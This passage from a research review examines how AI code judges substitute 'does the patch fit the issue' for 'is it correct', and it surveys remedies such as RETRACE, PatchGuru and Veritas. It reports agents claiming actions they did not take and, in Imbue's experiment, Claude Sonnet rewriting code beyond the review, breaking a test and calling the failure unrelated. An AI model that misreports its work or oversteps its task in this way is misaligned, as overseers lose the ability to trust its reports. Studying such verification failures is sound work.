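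Real results will be less tidy. Fit can have a small effect even when the judge can't see the description, perhaps because changes that address a report are also neater. The comparison between runs therefore matters more than either run alone. Acceptance rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so a uniform shift can look uneven.

The number of changes matters too. The 10-point lead of fit over correctness is the difference between the two groups where the questions have different answers (60 − 50). With 50 changes in each group, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the lead could easily be chance. Ruling that out would take roughly 190 changes in each. The rise in the effect of fit from 6 to 48 points is much easier to detect. Judges also vary from run to run. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated their experiments three times on a smaller set of functions, the differences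 in recall had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points.

Those two groups are also the hardest to fill. Coding agents supply incorrect changes that fit when their patches stop the reported symptom but fail a fuller set of tests. To get correct changes that don't fit, a team can take a correct change and add a bad suggestion to its bug report, such as a suggestion to add one to the page count. The same code then appears in two groups, so those groups don't differ in style. The team has to decide beforehand that ignoring a bad suggestion doesn't make a change incorrect, and should say so in its question to the judge.

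Zhao and colleagues recommend that studies of code judges report sensitivity to the prompt alongside accuracy. The effect of fit would be a suitable figure to report, and a successful remedy should reduce it without reducing the effect of correctness. None of the remedy studies below measured both effects, so their results show whether models did better at some task, but rarely whether they stopped answering the wrong question.

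### Hiding the issue and comparing afterwards

The most direct remedy is to withhold the description until the judge has worked out what the code does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built RETRACE on this idea in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. They argue that in an ordinary review "the issue itself supplies the interpretation under which the patch is reviewed", which can hide the ways a patch departs from the problem.

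RETRACE starts once a coding agent has written a patch for an issue, and uses the same model as the agent:

1. It reads the issue and the record of the agent's work, but not the patch. From these it reconstructs the evidence the agent relied on, the reasoning and the intended repair.
2. It reads the patch and a version of the record without the issue or any restatement of it. It then describes the problem that the patch appears to solve, including the behaviour before and after, the conditions that trigger it and the scope of the change.
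3. It compares this description with the real issue and returns "Same", "Partial" or "Different", with a list of the disagreements.
4. It checks the patch against the intended repair from the first step. It then either submits the patch or tells the agent to revise the code, the reasoning or both. After a revision, it repeats the checks until it is satisfied or runs out of attempts.

For `total // size + 1`, the second step might produce "the page count is one too low for every list". The bug report is only about 101 items, so a careful comparison could return "Partial" and send the patch back. But RETRACE's final comparison is still with the issue, which makes it a stricter test of whether the patch fits the issue. It catches a fault that isn't described there only if the fault shows up as a difference in scope.

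Li and colleagues tested RETRACE on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked. They compared it with Self-Refine, a method in which the model reviews its patch against the original issue and revises it up to three times. Both methods worked on top of an existing agent. The tests on the second agent, OpenHands, used 120 of the issues:

| Agent and model | Agent alone | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
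|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 281 of 500 (56.2%) | 274 (54.8%) | 316 (63.2%) |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 379 of 500 (75.8%) | 370 (74.0%) | 397 (79.4%) |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 64 (53.3%) | 68 (56.7%) |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 75 of 120 (62.5%) | 77 (64.2%) | 84 (70.0%) |

On mini-SWE-agent, reviewing against the visible issue slightly lowered the number of solved issues, while RETRACE raised it. This is some evidence for withholding the issue, but the OpenHands results are less clear. There, Self-Refine with GPT-5 mini achieved most of RETRACE's gain, and RETRACE's lead of four issues could be chance, since Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

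The study also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the issue. On 120 issues with GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 60 by itself, 68 with only the forward reconstruction (which is given the issue), 68 with only the backward one (which isn't) and 73 with the full system. A more direct test would run the backward reconstruction with the issue included. Li and colleagues also report how many issues the agents solved, which doesn't show how often a "Same" verdict was right.

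In this experiment, the extra steps more than doubled GPT-5 mini's input, from 26,300 to 60,600 tokens per issue, but the average cost fell from $0.07 to $0.06 because the provider charged less for repeated text and the agent wrote less. Vague issues remain a problem because a poor description provides little information for the comparison.

Withholding context has also helped in security review. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found that removing the author's description before review restored detection in half of the affected cases.

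### What a judge loses without the description

The main objection to withholding context is that the judge may need it to determine what the code is for. Both judges in the study by Cihan and colleagues were less accurate without the exercise's description. A judge that sees only `total // size + 1` can't determine whether the function should count pages or return the number of the next page, and the line could be correct for the second purpose.

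A team can ask separately whether the code is correct and whether the change fixes the reported problem. The judge first receives the code and a neutral statement of its purpose, such as "returns the number of pages needed to show every item". It looks for inputs on which the code fails and records its verdict on correctness. It receives the bug report only after that, and then says whether the change fixes the problem. The second answer should not overwrite the first, although the report may reveal a requirement that justifies checking the code again.

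This two-step procedure requires a second call to the model and a written statement of purpose. If a model writes that statement from the bug report, the report's mistakes may carry over. For a new feature, the description may be the only statement of purpose, and withholding it would leave nothing to judge against. RETRACE comes closest to testing this approach, but in it the model is asked about fit at the end and never asked separately about correctness.

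### Telling the judge what to disregard

A warning in the prompt takes far fewer resources. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested warnings about seven kinds of bias, usually with 500 pairs of answers for each. In the test of authority bias, the judge chose between a plain correct answer to a factual question and an incorrect one with invented citations. The warning, placed before the answers, named and described the bias. In an alternative method, the judge chose first, then critiqued its choice for signs of bias and decided again.

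| Judge | Authority bias: standard prompt | With a warning | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning helped much less with some other biases. When the incorrect answer had more professional formatting, the warning slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges. Self-criticism helped more consistently, improving results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it needs extra passes through the model.

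On authority bias, self-criticism corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. Yin and colleagues found that the model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its judgement unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This looks like another substitution, in which the model judged the answer's relevance instead of its truth.

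The large gains from the warning are hard to interpret because the invented citations always accompanied the wrong answer. A judge could score 100% by always choosing the answer without citations. The warning may have led the judges to ignore the citations, or only to favour answers without them. Adding citations to some of the correct answers would distinguish these effects, just as the four-case check distinguishes fit from correctness.

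A bug description is also harder to disregard than a false citation because it contains information the judge needs. The natural instruction is to treat the description as background and consider inputs it doesn't mention, but nobody seems to have tested this on code judges. Instructions helped only partly in the experiments with irrelevant sentences and swapped references.

### Evidence before a verdict

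Another approach is to make the judge give its evidence before its verdict. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked models whether two patches would pass and fail the same tests. The models could explore the project's files and read the tests, but could not run them. A template required them, before giving a conclusion, to state what each patch changed, trace each test through both versions, and give a counterexample if the results differed.

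One pair of patches was meant to fix how Django prints two-digit years before the year 1000. The first used `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. With ordinary reasoning, the model assumed this was Python's built-in `format` and judged the patches equivalent. When it used the template, it looked up the function and found that the file defined its own `format`, which expects a date and would crash when given a number.

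On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs and from 78.6% to 82.9% on non-equivalent pairs, so the model got better at the task and did not just favour one answer. With the template, it took about 2.8 times as many steps. It still got 19 pairs wrong. In roughly half of those, it missed a difference between the patches, usually because it had not traced all the relevant code.

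In a second test, the model compared 200 agent-written patches with known correct ones, and could read the tests that came with the correct fix. The template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% and Sonnet 4.5's from 84.5% to 91.5%.

These results depend on having good tests. If the only test of the page count uses 101 items, a careful trace confirms that `total // size + 1` passes. The template makes the judge check the stated cases carefully, but it doesn't add the 100-item case that would expose the bug.

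Asking the judge to invent the test cases is less reliable, at least with an older model. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for Python programs before judging them, without running anything. A false comment about the program's task then lowered acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points, compared with 10.8 under the ordinary prompt. But without any misleading comment, average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. Jin and Chen's results are another reason for caution, because their judges rejected more working code when asked for explanations and fixes.

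### Running the code

Running tests replaces the judge's opinion with an observation, provided someone can say what the code should do. In *PatchGuru*, Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model derive this expected behaviour from the text of a pull request and any linked issues. PatchGuru writes a small program containing the old and new versions of a function. It then adds assertions (statements that must hold when the program runs) about which behaviour should stay the same, which should change and which is new.

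If every assertion holds, the model broadens them and tries more unusual inputs. If one fails, the model decides whether the code or the assertion is at fault. One pull request for Marshmallow, a Python library, was supposed to make the library accept addresses beginning with `file://`. The first assertions passed. The model then tried `FILE://` in capitals, which the new code wrongly rejected.

This design could catch the page-count fault. The bug report concerns 101 items, so the result for 100 should stay the same, and `total // size + 1` would fail an assertion that checks this. But if the report proposes adding one to the result, the model might assert that the new result always equals the old result plus one. The faulty line would then pass for every input, and the correct formula would fail at 100. Running the code can't show whether the assertion itself is right.

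Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru on 400 merged pull requests from four Python projects. It produced usable assertions for 336 and raised 39 warnings, of which 24 were genuine. Twelve of those 24 were previously unknown bugs still present in the projects, and the maintainers confirmed all twelve. The changes had already passed human review and the projects' own tests, so this is good evidence that PatchGuru finds faults those checks miss. Each pull request took 8.9 minutes and cost $0.07 on average.

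Seven of the 24 genuine warnings concerned code that behaved well but was described inaccurately. These warnings help whoever maintains the documentation, but a team using PatchGuru to decide whether code is correct would have to count them as false alarms. For that team, 17 of the 39 warnings were right.

The tool also assumes that the old code was correct, so it can miss a fault that the change leaves in place. It handles only changes to a single function. Of the 15 false warnings, eight came from unrealistic inputs and three from incorrect assertions about what the developer intended. Without the model's review of its own failures, PatchGuru would have raised 195 warnings, and the researchers estimate that only about 13% of them would have been genuine.

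In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the checking program before any solution exists. It receives the task and its starting files, but no official test or reference answer. It also receives a description of the evidence the checker will get, a searchable library of rules that tasks leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that a correct solution must pass even if it looks different from the expected one.

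The rule library covers requirements for correctness that a task description can leave out. A request for a refund, for example, may not mention that company policy requires the customer's confirmation first. Veritas also checks the final state of the system before it considers what an agent wrote, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with those of the official tests. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance, and it counts a missing verdict as an error. With the same model, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, while the best of seven other coding agents scored 0.73 and 0.69. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas scored 0.47 against 0.39. With the newer model GPT-5.6-sol, the vendor's own agent did better than Veritas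 on all three test sets that relied on running code and had usable results.

The checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, those written by Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Extra information made this worse when the model lacked guidance on how to use it. On the customer-service tasks, the plain agent scored 0.56, but it scored 0.25 when given the evidence list and the rule library without the nine principles, because it wrote more checks and rejected more correct solutions. The same information helped when the agent also had the principles.

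### Training with irrelevant documents

Developers can also train the model on examples with irrelevant context, as Yandex's Alice AI team did in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). To teach their model to handle long texts, they had trained it on questions whose answers appeared in the supplied documents, and it came to rely on documents too heavily. When the team gave it factual questions along with related documents that lacked the answer, its scores fell by 30% to 40% compared with the same questions without documents. Training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

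These figures are relative, so a model that scored 60% without documents would score between 36% and 42% with them before the extra training, and 54% after it. The remedy requires another round of training, which only the developer or someone with access to the model's weights can do. Like the reward that Lee and colleagues used, this training targets distraction, so it might not help a judge that checks code against a relevant bug report.

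The same team found that training can also create a form of question substitution. Their training data included an ambiguous Russian question about crows laying eggs, paired with an answer about the number of eggs. When they later asked a similarly worded question about how long incubation takes, the model gave the number of eggs. With one worked example in the prompt, it described the breeding season, and with two, it answered the intended question. This is a single case, but it suggests that removing ambiguous examples from the training data might help as much as adding distractors.

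### Harm after a valid review

Even an accurate review can lead to worse code if another model acts on it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent wrote a fix, a second reviewed it and a third addressed the comments. In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours. The reviewer accurately pointed out that the fix had no new tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noted the failure but called it unrelated and finished.

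To see how often this happens, Imbue took 15 tasks whose fixes already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, and in six of those eight the issue was a request for more tests. After the third agent addressed the issues, one of the 15 fixes no longer worked. A team that treated any comment as a verdict of "incorrect" would have flagged more than half of these working fixes, mostly for a reason unrelated to whether they worked.

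The weaker model, Sonnet, changed more code when the review was more detailed. On average, it changed 46 lines with the full review and 19 with a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9. On one task, the original fix passed 16 of 17 tests. With the summary, Sonnet changed four lines and the score stayed the same. With the full review, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and only 8 tests passed. The longer text seems to have given Sonnet enough material to attempt its own redesign, which is a different failure from misjudging the code.

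Imbue's remedy was to let the agent skip an issue when it wasn't confident. The original instruction was to fix the issues identified. The versions that allowed skipping eliminated the severe failures, and their exact wording made little difference. The drawback is that the agent leaves some real problems for a person to fix.

Reviews did help on some tasks, including one where every version of the third agent fixed a fault that the first had missed. Across the experiments, the average score did not change significantly. But the failures are another reason to measure false alarms when testing a remedy. If a stricter judge flags more working code and an agent automatically acts on each flag, the agent will break some of that code.
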